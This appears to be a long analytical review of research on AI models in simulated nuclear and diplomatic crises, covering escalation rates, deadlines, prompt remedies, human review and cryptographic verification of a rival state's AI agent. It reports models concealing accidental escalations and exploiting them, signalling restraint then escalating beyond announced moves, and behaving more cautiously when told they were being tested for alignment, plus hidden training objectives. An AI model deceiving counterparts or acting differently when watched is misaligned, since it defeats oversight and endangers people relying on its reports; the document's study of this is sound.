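Payne also built accidents into the simulation. When a model chose a nuclear option, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that choice with one up to three rungs higher. Only the model that had made the choice was told that the escalation was accidental.

This table shows how often each model reached the main thresholds.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical use (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
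|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each percentage is out of 14, because a model's game against itself counts twice, once for each side. Claude therefore reached the tactical threshold 12 times and GPT-5.2 nine times. A gap of three in so few games could easily be chance, so that column is weak evidence of how the models rank.

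### What the figure of 95 per cent counts

Payne reports that both sides used nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games and, in another passage, that at least one side reached the tactical threshold in 95 per cent. Both figures can be correct, since each corresponds to 20 of the 21 games. Only one of the 42 sides never signalled, so both sides signalled in 20 games. The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond signalling.

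The 95 per cent figure is the share of games in which tactical nuclear weapons were deployed, while the 86, 79 and 64 per cent in the table show how often each model deployed them. Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?*, a blog post about the results, that this happened in "almost all games".

Even 20 may be slightly too high a count of the games in which either side used a nuclear weapon. The ladder ranks a threat to destroy cities above an actual tactical strike, so a model that jumped straight to the threat would pass the 450 mark without using a nuclear weapon. According to an appendix, models made such threats three times when neither side had yet used one. The corrected count would still be most of the games.

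### Deadlines, accidents and GPT-5.2

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at that point won. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than any other model's.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Times GPT-5.2 reached the tactical threshold | 1 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
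| GPT-5.2's median highest score on the ladder | 175 | 900 |
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint, acted with restraint and lost. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it. With a deadline, it stayed cautious for much of the game and then escalated sharply near the end. Opponents that had learned to expect caution failed to predict this. GPT-5.2 played only 12 games against other models, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If deadlines made no difference, the chance of a split this uneven would be less than 2 per cent.

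However, the deadline games also had different stories, and some of these strongly encouraged nuclear use. In one scenario, the model was told in its briefing that a nuclear attack was imminent and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the destruction of the state, and the model was told that "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The best evidence that the deadline itself had an effect comes from a scenario about mining rights, where nobody's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of one of these games, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", and won with a tactical nuclear strike.

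Real disputes often involve deadlines, such as ultimatums and the expiry dates of tariff truces. An agent that passed months of tests without deadlines might behave quite differently the night before a truce expires.

GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war in two games, both times by accident. It had chosen the final warning (950) in one and a campaign of several tactical strikes (725) in the other, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and population. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these attacks as the model's choices, but the main text contradicts this. Without accidents, the last column of the threshold table would be 0, 7 and 0 per cent. The 7 per cent is for Gemini, which deliberately launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike.

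On the turn of its second accident, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, so the accident rule alone caused the gap between its last signal and the result. Payne presents the accident as the end of a long deception, in which the model built up a reputation for bluffing and then exploited it. The opponent did badly misjudge what was coming.

Accidental escalation occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The models responsible knew it was an accident, and their instructions prompted them to consider telling their opponent, but none ever did. Some tried to exploit the confusion, for instance by using the accident to appear more reckless than they were. Opponents could not see that the escalation was unintended and attributed it to aggression or bad faith. A state could make the same mistake if a company's agent from a rival state entered its servers by mistake.

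### Signals and actions

Claude's actions matched its signals 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 75 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. When actions and signals differed, GPT-5.2 did less than it had announced more often than it did more, Claude did the reverse, and Gemini did both about equally often.

An action counts here as matching the signal if it scored within 50 points of it. This threshold is strict at the top of the ladder but very loose at the bottom, where a model that announced a formal protest (3) and sent troops across the border (50) would count as a match.

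How closely Claude's actions matched its signals also depended on the stakes. When its actions scored below 200, 84 per cent matched. Between 200 and 500, only 27 per cent did, and 70 per cent went further than it had announced. Above 500, 60 per cent went further. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust in small matters and exploiting it in large ones. One passage of Claude's private reasoning fits that reading, describing a sudden escalation as a way to exploit its opponent's expectation of restraint. But grouping the moves by how severe they were exaggerates the pattern, because the most extreme actions are the most likely to exceed the signals that preceded them.

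Even the modest version of this finding matters for diplomacy. Suppose State B's agent keeps its promises about customs inspections for a year. State A might take this as evidence that the agent would also keep a promise not to attack a power grid. Claude's record in these games suggests that this inference would be a mistake.

### The unused concessions

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint, through stopping military activity and proposing a ceasefire, to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing. The models reduced the violence fairly often, but the most conciliatory action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices.

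Opponents rarely backed down after threats either. After any nuclear action, including signalling, the opponent chose a lower rung on its next turn in 25 per cent of cases. For tactical nuclear use alone, the main text of the paper gives 18 per cent, an appendix gives 14 per cent and the blog post gives 25 per cent. Models also issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent backed down after 27 per cent of them. Opponents sometimes stepped down when nobody had threatened them, and without knowing how often, it is hard to tell whether the threats had any effect, although the low rates seem to count against the idea that a firm commitment makes a rival yield.

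Payne says that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to give statistical confidence in all of them. The paper is also careless in places. For example, it counts eight comeback victories in one table and 12 in a later passage, though the definitions may differ. The most reliable results seem to be those that hardly depend on exact counts: all three models readily crossed the nuclear threshold under these rules, GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when there was a deadline, and no model conceded.

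### When models chose restraint

Six months earlier, the same researcher had found nearly the opposite. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested whether models follow prospect theory, psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people take more risks when they feel they are losing than when they feel they are ahead. The models were GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4, one of which reasoned at length before answering.

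In each crisis the model could negotiate, match the other side's move or escalate. Negotiating guaranteed half a point, matching gave a 50 per cent chance of one point, and escalating gave a 25 per cent chance of two points. All three options were therefore worth half a point on average and differed only in risk. Half the prompts described the points as something to gain, and the other half described them as a loss to prevent.

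In about 720 decisions on a maritime crisis, a border dispute and a trade-route conflict, the models chose to escalate only once. Their milder choices did follow prospect theory, in that they matched the other side's move more often when they stood to lose than when they stood to gain. The rates were 75 and 45 per cent in the maritime crisis, and 75 and 32 per cent in the border dispute. In the trade-route conflict, they mostly negotiated whether they stood to lose or gain.

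The models' caution depended heavily on how the problem was presented. In a sports scenario with the same odds, models that were behind took the riskiest option 86 per cent of the time. When Payne presented the border dispute in French, they escalated in 12 of 245 decisions. That is only 5 per cent, but a foreign ministry that works in French could not rely solely on a safety test in English. When the problem consisted only of symbols, both models Payne tried no longer treated gains and losses differently.

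Matching a rival's moves is restrained only compared with escalating. In Richardson's arms-race model, a state that always answers in kind has a reaction of about k = 1, the boundary between an arms race that stabilizes and one that grows without limit.

Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both of Payne's experiments, which provides probably the most useful comparison in the literature. In the 2025 experiment, the model made a single decision, no opponent replied, and escalating brought no more on average than negotiating. Its two versions together escalated at most once in the English-language crises. In the 2026 experiment, the crisis lasted many turns, and the side that escalated further usually gained ground. The model reached the tactical nuclear threshold 12 times out of 14. Rating Claude Sonnet 4 as either cautious or aggressive would have badly misdescribed its behavior in one of the two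 experiments.

### Six models and the students they disagreed with

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) used crisis exercises that US universities had already run with students. Three of the four exercises concerned disputes between states: one on the Middle East, one on the trade war and tensions over Taiwan, and one on the Arctic, including the quarrel over Greenland. The fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. Student groups played governments, companies or other organisations, and each round they chose one economic, one security and one political action from short lists. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, then received the same briefings and lists.

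In the first round, the models agreed with the students on between 25 per cent (xAI's Grok 4.1) and 54 per cent (Gemini) of choices. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Picking at random from each list of three to six options would produce agreement of roughly 17 to 33 per cent, so the models predicted the students' second-round choices about as well as chance. Part of the fall may come from the design, because the wildfire exercise, where models and students agreed most, had only one round and so raised only the first-round figures.

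The models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little about defeating an adversary. But all six chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The increase was especially clear in Gemini and Claude, while ChatGPT stayed comparatively steady. The students also escalated moderately. The missing wildfire exercise may also have exaggerated this rise, if its options were milder. Still, an official who read only an agent's explanations would be more reassured than one who looked at its actions.

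These results are evidence of restraint only in that nobody started a nuclear war, and the menus of economic, security and political measures gave the models far less opportunity to start one than Payne's ladder did. The human participants were students rather than experienced officials, and agreeing with them does not prove good judgement. ChatGPT's relative steadiness is consistent with GPT-5.2's caution in Payne's games without deadlines, but two rounds are too few to show how ChatGPT would act at the end of a long crisis.

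### Older and newer models

None of the models in these experiments is among the strongest today. Payne used a version of Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, and a month after his paper appeared, Solopova and colleagues were testing the newer Sonnet 4.6.

The studies from 2024 gave some reason to hope that newer models would escalate less. In the neutral scenario that Rivera and colleagues ran, GPT-3.5 used nuclear weapons and GPT-4 did not, and Lamparth and colleagues found GPT-3.5 more likely than its two successors to fire on Chinese ships. GPT-5.2 is more capable than any of them, and it chose nuclear strikes when it was running out of time. But it played a different game, so its results cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones. To find out whether models are becoming more restrained, researchers would have to test old and new ones in the same crisis. Jensen and colleagues kept most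 of their scenarios secret so that they could do this with later models, and Payne calls for similar tracking across model generations.

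## Why models escalate in simulations, and whether governments' agents would

Claude Sonnet 4 almost never escalated in one of Payne's experiments but reached the tactical nuclear threshold in most games in the other, so something besides the model must affect how far it escalates. Researchers have proposed three causes: the text that models learn from, the objective a player receives, and the rules of the game. A government needs to know which of these is responsible because the remedies differ. It would have to retrain a model that learned the habit from text, or rewrite a bad objective. If the escalation comes only from the rules of a game, it might never occur in a ministry.

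### Training on the literature of deterrence

Most published work on nuclear crises is about threats, resolve and deterrence, and comparatively little explains how to back down. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think this is a plausible reason why models escalate. Governments' public statements add to the imbalance, because a state that relies on deterrence has to sound willing to use nuclear weapons, while the doubts its officials raise in private rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie also see a shortage of writing on how to accept defeat when the alternative is nuclear war, which would fit Payne's games, where the models never made concessions.

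If the training-text explanation is right, a model should escalate under many different rules and objectives, and its behaviour should change with the text it draws on. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. A model advises a state called Alpha after nine scripted rounds of escalation and chooses one action for the tenth. Only the language varies. According to a summary of the result in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The training-text explanation would predict this, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki are prominent in Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, but a change of language can also alter a model's answers for other reasons.

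Models also sometimes repeat history instead of reasoning about the game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) mentions a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A model trained on many accounts of brinkmanship might reproduce it in the same way.

But training text cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 had learned from the same text in both of Payne's experiments. Later training also matters. In the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4-Base was the only model without safety training, and it used nuclear weapons by far the most.

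### A player with orders to win

League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, favour a different explanation, that escalation depends on the objective a player is given. In their wargame, AI players led two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

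An order like this gives no credit for a stalemate acceptable to both sides, so it resembles an objective with a high rival weight. A government might well give such an order. But League and Dawson played each version only a few times, and they say they cannot separate the objective from other possible causes. For example, if Red still had its extra weapons in the third version, the weapons and the objective may have produced the result together.

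A wargame held in November 2025 gives their view some support. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform near Svalbard. Its instructions included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard vessels, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. But over five turns it stayed below the threshold of open conflict and never made a direct nuclear threat.

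Wolfe attributes this caution partly to the penalty and partly to training on a broad range of text, which seems to make models default to measured, consensus answers. Panda and Reddie expect nearly the opposite from training text. The exercise had only one game and no version without the penalty, so it cannot show who is right. Some participants noticed that ChatGPT kept up the pressure regardless of what NATO did. The penalty may therefore have limited how far ChatGPT escalated without making it respond to restraint.

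### Menus, deadlines and players who cannot die

Payne's rules generally rewarded escalation with territory. Leaders in those games did not have to face a parliament or a general who refused an order, and they could not die. People also behave differently in games than in reality. League and Dawson note that wargames give human players a strong bias towards action. Proud Prophet, a US wargame of 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, according to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025). Research from 2021, cited in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), found that computer-assisted wargames could lead to more rational play but also to more nuclear use.

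A fixed menu of actions may contribute to escalation, because a player who sees "nuclear strike" on a list may take it as a normal option. The nuclear benchmark suggests that the menu is not enough by itself. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered questions based on 76 crisis scenarios by choosing among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

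GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear threshold in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's experiment. Part of the difference from shorter games is that these lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave players more chances to use nuclear weapons. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. That is less than half of GPT-5.2's rate, so something else about the longer games probably made nuclear use more likely.

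Jensen and colleagues also checked whether their answer options left out responses that the models would have preferred. They repeated a sample of the questions with a "None of the above" option, which models chose in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 28 of 72 on the other three subjects, including arms control. Two experts compared the 40 alternatives the models gave with each model's usual answer. In 28 cases, at least one expert judged that the two matched. Of the other 12 alternatives, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four were more forceful. The fixed options therefore distorted some answers, mostly by leaving out conditional ones, such as cooperating on arms control if the other side also cooperates.

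The scenarios in Payne's deadline games may also have contributed to escalation, since some included a warning that the model's state might not survive. In a similar test in the benchmark, adding two sentences, one saying that the situation endangered the state's survival and one raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, increased GPT-5.2's choice of a nuclear threat or nuclear use by only 4.2 percentage points. Such wording alone seems unlikely to explain why GPT-5.2 reached the tactical threshold in one of six games without a deadline and all eight with one. The deadline, the reward for holding more territory and an opponent who hits back are more likely causes. However, a reward for territory is itself an objective, so the explanations overlap.

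### An experiment to separate the causes

League and Dawson propose to start with one scenario and one fixed version of a model. Some players would choose their own aims and others would receive a goal. Within each group, some would pick moves from a menu and others would write their own. They expect a few hundred games to be enough. Adding more models and a human control group would test the other explanations. The table shows what should happen to nuclear use if each cause acted alone.

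| Change to the game | Training text is the cause | Objective is the cause | Menu is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to settle the dispute on one's own terms | Little change | Large rise | Little change |
| Players write their own moves | Little change | Little change | Large fall |
| Extra training on crises that ended in concessions | Large fall | Little change | Little change |
| People play instead of models | Large fall | Little change | Little change |

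Testing the third row requires two copies of the same model, one given extra training on text about such crises and the other on the same amount of unrelated text. Comparing models from different companies would be a weaker test because they differ in much more than their training text. For the last row, officials who have never studied deterrence would make a better control group than nuclear strategists, who have read the same books the models were trained on. Researchers could test deadlines and rewards for territory in the same way as menus.

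The causes may also reinforce each other. An order to win might lead a model to draw on examples of coercion in its training data. If so, the order would have less effect on the copy trained on texts about concessions. An experiment that changed one cause at a time would miss this.

Researchers also need enough games to detect an effect. Suppose the order to settle the dispute raises the share of games with nuclear use from 30 to 60 per cent. With 50 games for each of the four combinations of objective and moves, or 200 per model, researchers would almost always detect the effect. With only three games with the order and three without, the difference would not be statistically significant even if nuclear weapons were used in all three games of one group and none of the other. Human teams are harder to recruit. If researchers divided 48 of them, the number Lamparth and colleagues had, into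 two equal groups, they would detect a difference of 30 to 60 per cent only a little more than half the time.

Running a game many times cannot correct a fault that is present in every run. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) warns, for example, that a model can return a correctly formatted move without keeping track of the game or working out the payoffs. Researchers should therefore ask each player, before it moves, who is ahead and what it could lose with each option. Testing several scenarios would also help, since the story can change a model's choices even when the underlying game stays the same.

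### Prompts and settings that reduce escalation

A ministry may not want to wait to learn why models escalate if it can find a simple remedy. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model they expected to escalate easily, to rerun the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' eight-nation wargame. They tried two kinds of change that need little technical skill.

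The first was to lower the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The second was to add fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words. One addition summarised research on escalation. Another asked each nation to write private thoughts on balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking others, and a third asked for private thoughts on de-escalation. Each version ran ten times.

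| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Private thoughts on balancing risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking for thoughts on de-escalation also cut violent actions by more than 80 per cent and eliminated nuclear ones, which were already rare. Scores still rose over the 14 days, but they ended at 6.5 instead of 11.1. Telling models about escalation helped much less than asking them to plan against it. A model can process a stated priority without planning how to meet it, which may help explain why GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire when Lamparth and colleagues listed avoiding escalation among the president's priorities.

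Lowering the temperature is a less dependable remedy. It makes a model choose its most likely action more consistently, which helps only if that action is mild. For example, GPT-5.2 escalated in every one of Payne's games with a deadline, so a lower temperature would probably not have prevented it.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are "premature". One small model in one game is limited evidence for that conclusion. They acknowledge that the game cannot measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so an agent that conceded everything could score very well.

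The results also don't show that restraint would survive a rival who exploits it. In each version, the same model ran all eight nations with the same setting or instructions, so no restrained nation faced an unrestrained one. Payne's games did include such contests, and in those without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back and never won. In the game of Chicken described earlier, a state that always yields to a rival that always stands firm loses 1 each round, so after ten rounds it has lost as much as it would have in a collision. Well before then, its government would probably stop asking its agent for thoughts on de-escalation.

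A proper test would match a restrained agent against an unrestrained one and against one ordered to exploit restraint. It would record what each state gained and how far the crisis escalated. It should also include an agent that starts with restraint but answers an attack with a limited response. Such an agent might give up less, although a response as strong as the attack could prolong the exchange of attacks.

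### What a simulation can show about a ministry

Panda and Reddie object that games between models produce data on models, not on how people would fight a nuclear war. That is a good reason not to use these games to predict what a human cabinet would do. But a model is the right thing to study if the question is how a government's AI agent would behave, and League and Dawson defend such games on similar grounds.

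Some features that make these games look artificial would also be present in a ministry. An agent with authority to act within limits chooses from something like a menu, because officials have listed what it may do. Someone has written its objective, and it may face a deadline, such as the end of a tariff truce. Like the models in the games, it cannot die, although the people it acts for can. The largest differences are that real actions often take days and that courts, allies and voters can intervene.

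A model may also behave differently when told it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied the forecasts of success, domestic support, casualties and economic cost. Half of the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

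The sentence also changed what the models responded to. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, and Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight they gave to civilian lives. A ministry that tested an agent with an obvious safety exam might therefore approve it for caution it would not show at work. A test that looks like a game could instead make an agent seem more willing to take risks than it would be at work, since models took far more risks in Payne's sports scenario than in his crises with the same odds.

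There is little other research for a ministry to consult. Pozniak and Sania found 12 evaluations among 79,954 records, and only five directly concerned real-world statecraft, including the wargame studies by Rivera and by Lamparth and their colleagues. The search covered titles and abstracts from 2018 to April 2026. It missed at least one relevant paper, the benchmark of 400 foreign-policy scenarios, which Pozniak and Sania cite in the same article. The true number is therefore higher, but almost certainly still very small.

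No simulation can establish how often a government's agent would start a conflict, because nobody has a record of real cases to compare it with. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* offers a partial check, since its author used tabletop exercises and political-military analysis and reached conclusions similar to the models'. This agreement is weak evidence, because the people and the models may have learned from the same strategists.

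Simulations can still expose faults, even if they can't predict how often those faults would occur. The Proud Prophet war game didn't measure the probability of nuclear war, but the European Leadership Network credits it with helping to turn US policy against the belief that escalation could be controlled. In Payne's games, for example, models that had escalated by accident never told their opponents about the accident. A government could require its agent to report such accidents at once, without knowing how often they would happen.

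An agent that shows no faults in testing may still be unsafe, because testers may have missed the situation that matters. In some industries, including nuclear power, operators have to write a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for a tariff agent would need to specify the model version, its objective, its limits and the kinds of opponent it had faced in tests. It would also need several runs of each test, because the models in the nuclear benchmark gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. When the supplier updated the model, the ministry would have to make the case again.

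### Whether an official would restrain the agent

Most governments would start by having an official approve what the agent proposes. This has no effect if officials approve everything unchanged, but even modest changes could make a large difference. In the unstable version of Richardson's arms race model, each state responds with 1.1 times what its rival did. If officials on both sides cut every proposed response by a tenth, the figure falls to 0.99 and the exchange slowly dies out. If only one side makes cuts, its officials have to reduce each response by about 18 per cent for the exchange to die out.

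People may defer to an AI's recommendation or depart from it, as two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 show. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team in a Pacific wargame that used Donovan, a Scale AI system built on GPT-4o, which recommended a plan that ignored resource limits. The players noticed the flaw after half an hour, but one of them still deferred to the plan because "The machine said it was okay." In the other exercise, Army strategists in training prepared a response to a Chinese cyberattack, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation.

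In the second exercise, neither the students nor the model brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator considered an important omission. Reviewers can tone down a proposal and still miss what the agent left out. Neither exercise had a comparison team without the model, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

Review by officials could make a state's policy more aggressive than the agent's proposal. In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, the models were more likely than the human experts to hold fire unless the other side fired first. A hawkish minister might strengthen a mild proposal, or use the agent's recommendation as cover for a decision already made.

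Pozniak and Sania recommend comparing people alone, models alone and the two together. That comparison is needed to learn whether officials would pass on an agent's escalation or remove it. Researchers could adapt Shaw and Nave's method of planting wrong answers in a chatbot. Teams of officials would play the same crisis with an agent that proposes each move. For half the teams, the researchers would secretly replace each proposal with one that is a rung higher on the escalation ladder. If those teams' final decisions were also about a rung higher than the other teams', the officials would be passing on the agent's escalation. If both groups made similar decisions, the officials would be removing it.

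## How a government could check what a rival's agent is set to pursue

A ministry can test its own agent as often as it likes, read its instructions and question its supplier, but a rival state can do none of this. Suppose State B announces that its tariff agent protects State B's steelmakers and gives no credit for harm to State A, meaning its rival weight λ is zero. State A's trade minister would like to believe this, because she could then set milder limits for her own agent.

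The announcement combines six claims, and each needs different evidence. The table gives the best available check for each claim and how well it would work at the end of 2026, assuming State B cooperates.

| Claim | Best available check | Can a rival check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| State B runs the model it has declared | Cryptographic proofs, or repeating the calculation | Yes, with research software |
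| The model receives the declared instructions and data | Proofs that cover the instructions | Instructions yes, truth of the data mostly no |
| The agent's conduct follows its instructions | Joint tests and audits for hidden objectives | Only weakly |
| This agent really makes the decisions | A proof attached to every published decision | Partly for tariffs, not for secret operations |
| Officials and suppliers have reason to keep it so | Records, interviews and whistleblowers | Partly, with unknown reliability |
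| Nothing changes after the inspection | New proofs with every decision | Changes to the model yes, changes of intention no |

State A needs all six to be true. If it were 90 per cent sure of each, and its doubts were independent, it would be only 53 per cent sure of the whole announcement.

### Proving which model is running

State B could start by publishing a fingerprint of its model's numerical weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe a common method in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. A program encodes the weights, cuts them into blocks and turns each block into a hash, a short string that changes if anything in the block changes. It then combines the hashes and hashes them again, repeating this until one string remains. Cryptographers call that string a commitment, but it commits State B only to a particular file, not to a policy.

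When the agent makes a decision, State B attaches a proof that the committed weights produced this output from this input. The software rewrites the model's arithmetic as equations. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The two sides check a sum in rounds. Each round uses a random challenge that State B cannot predict and halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A false sum would almost certainly fail this check. State A does not have to repeat the calculation, and if the proof is zero-knowledge, State A learns nothing about the weights except that the claim is true.

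Until recently, such proofs took far too long to produce. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) called them impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights (a token is a word or part of a word). That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a whole 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Checking the proof took 19 seconds on a single core of an ordinary processor. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so a proof could easily accompany a tariff order but would arrive well after a two-second response to an intrusion.

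Solberg's system has two drawbacks for rival governments. First, it works only with a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary models round their results differently on different machines. On a standard set of texts, this version and the original preferred the same next token 86.3 per cent of the time. State B would therefore have to govern with the whole-number version, and inspectors would have to test that version too. Second, the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Solberg describes a competing system from Anthropic, FlashProve, that hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion of them, but by default each of its proofs checks only one token.

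### Secure chips and repeated calculations

Attestation gets similar evidence from hardware. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it hashes the software it loads and signs the hash together with a random number, which State A supplies to make sure the answer is fresh. State A checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the declared software. Modern processors and some AI chips already offer this, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the web page of a workshop on AI verification.

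Attestation is fast, but State A has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and State B has the chips in its own building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues of ways to check a chip for sabotage. The survey concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, and nobody can patch the sabotage after the chip is installed. If the manufacturer is in State A or State B, the other state has an obvious reason to distrust it.

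An inspector could instead run the calculation again, but the same input often gives slightly different results because the order in which a machine adds numbers affects the rounding. Karvonen and colleagues reduce the problem by giving both parties the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. More than 98 per cent of tokens then matched, and 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly when a heavily compressed copy had replaced the model. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also reproduces the rounding. The operator has to record the exact weights, the software versions, the type of chip, how the chips divide the work and how many requests they process at once. An inspector can then match the result to the last bit, even on ordinary processors.

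Suppose State B misreports one record in a thousand. Checking 3,200 random records would catch at least one false record with 96 per cent probability, however many records there are. Cankaya estimates that this would take about three server processors a day, or probably at least 30 once they have to reproduce every rounding step. But if State B misreports only the one decision that matters, out of a million, the same 3,200 checks have a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. State A should check every decision on tariffs and sanctions, since there are few of them, and keep sampling for routine work.

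Cankaya tested running models, but not training them, and only on Nvidia chips. Anyone who repeats the calculation also needs the weights, which State B would be very unlikely to give a rival, so the work would have to happen in a facility that neither state controls alone. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes less computation. It follows a few paths through the model's calculation, on the reasoning that a substantially different model could not reproduce the same internal values. This check might miss a slightly altered copy, and a small amount of extra training could be enough to make an agent hostile.

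### Instructions, briefings and data

The same model can be mild or aggressive depending on its instructions, so State B's proof has to cover those too. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes proofs that commit a provider to hidden instructions as well as hidden weights. A neutral inspector could read State B's instructions once, and each later proof would show State A that they had not changed, without revealing them.

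Song's method also works on the model in its ordinary form, by checking a random sample of the calculation. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. A customer who suspects a supplier of running a cheaper model can tolerate this, but in a reply to State A, one changed word could turn an acceptance into a refusal. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth requires about 6.6 times as many samples, and would still allow many words in a diplomatic note to be changed.

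Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, suggest certificates showing which tools an agent can use and how much it may do without approval. State A would learn from them whether the agent can only draft a tariff order or can also put it into force.

None of these methods can show that the information an agent receives is true, and Song lists the truth of outside sources among the things the system does not cover. If State B's customs office wrongly tells the agent that imports of State A's steel have doubled, the agent may impose a heavy duty even if its instructions are harmless. State A could check the customs figures against its own export records, but it has no such check on State B's intelligence reports.

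### Testing for a hidden objective

Training can give a model an aim that is not in its instructions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model specification, a written statement of how a model is meant to behave. It acknowledges that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour, and that verifying such properties to another country is an open technical problem.

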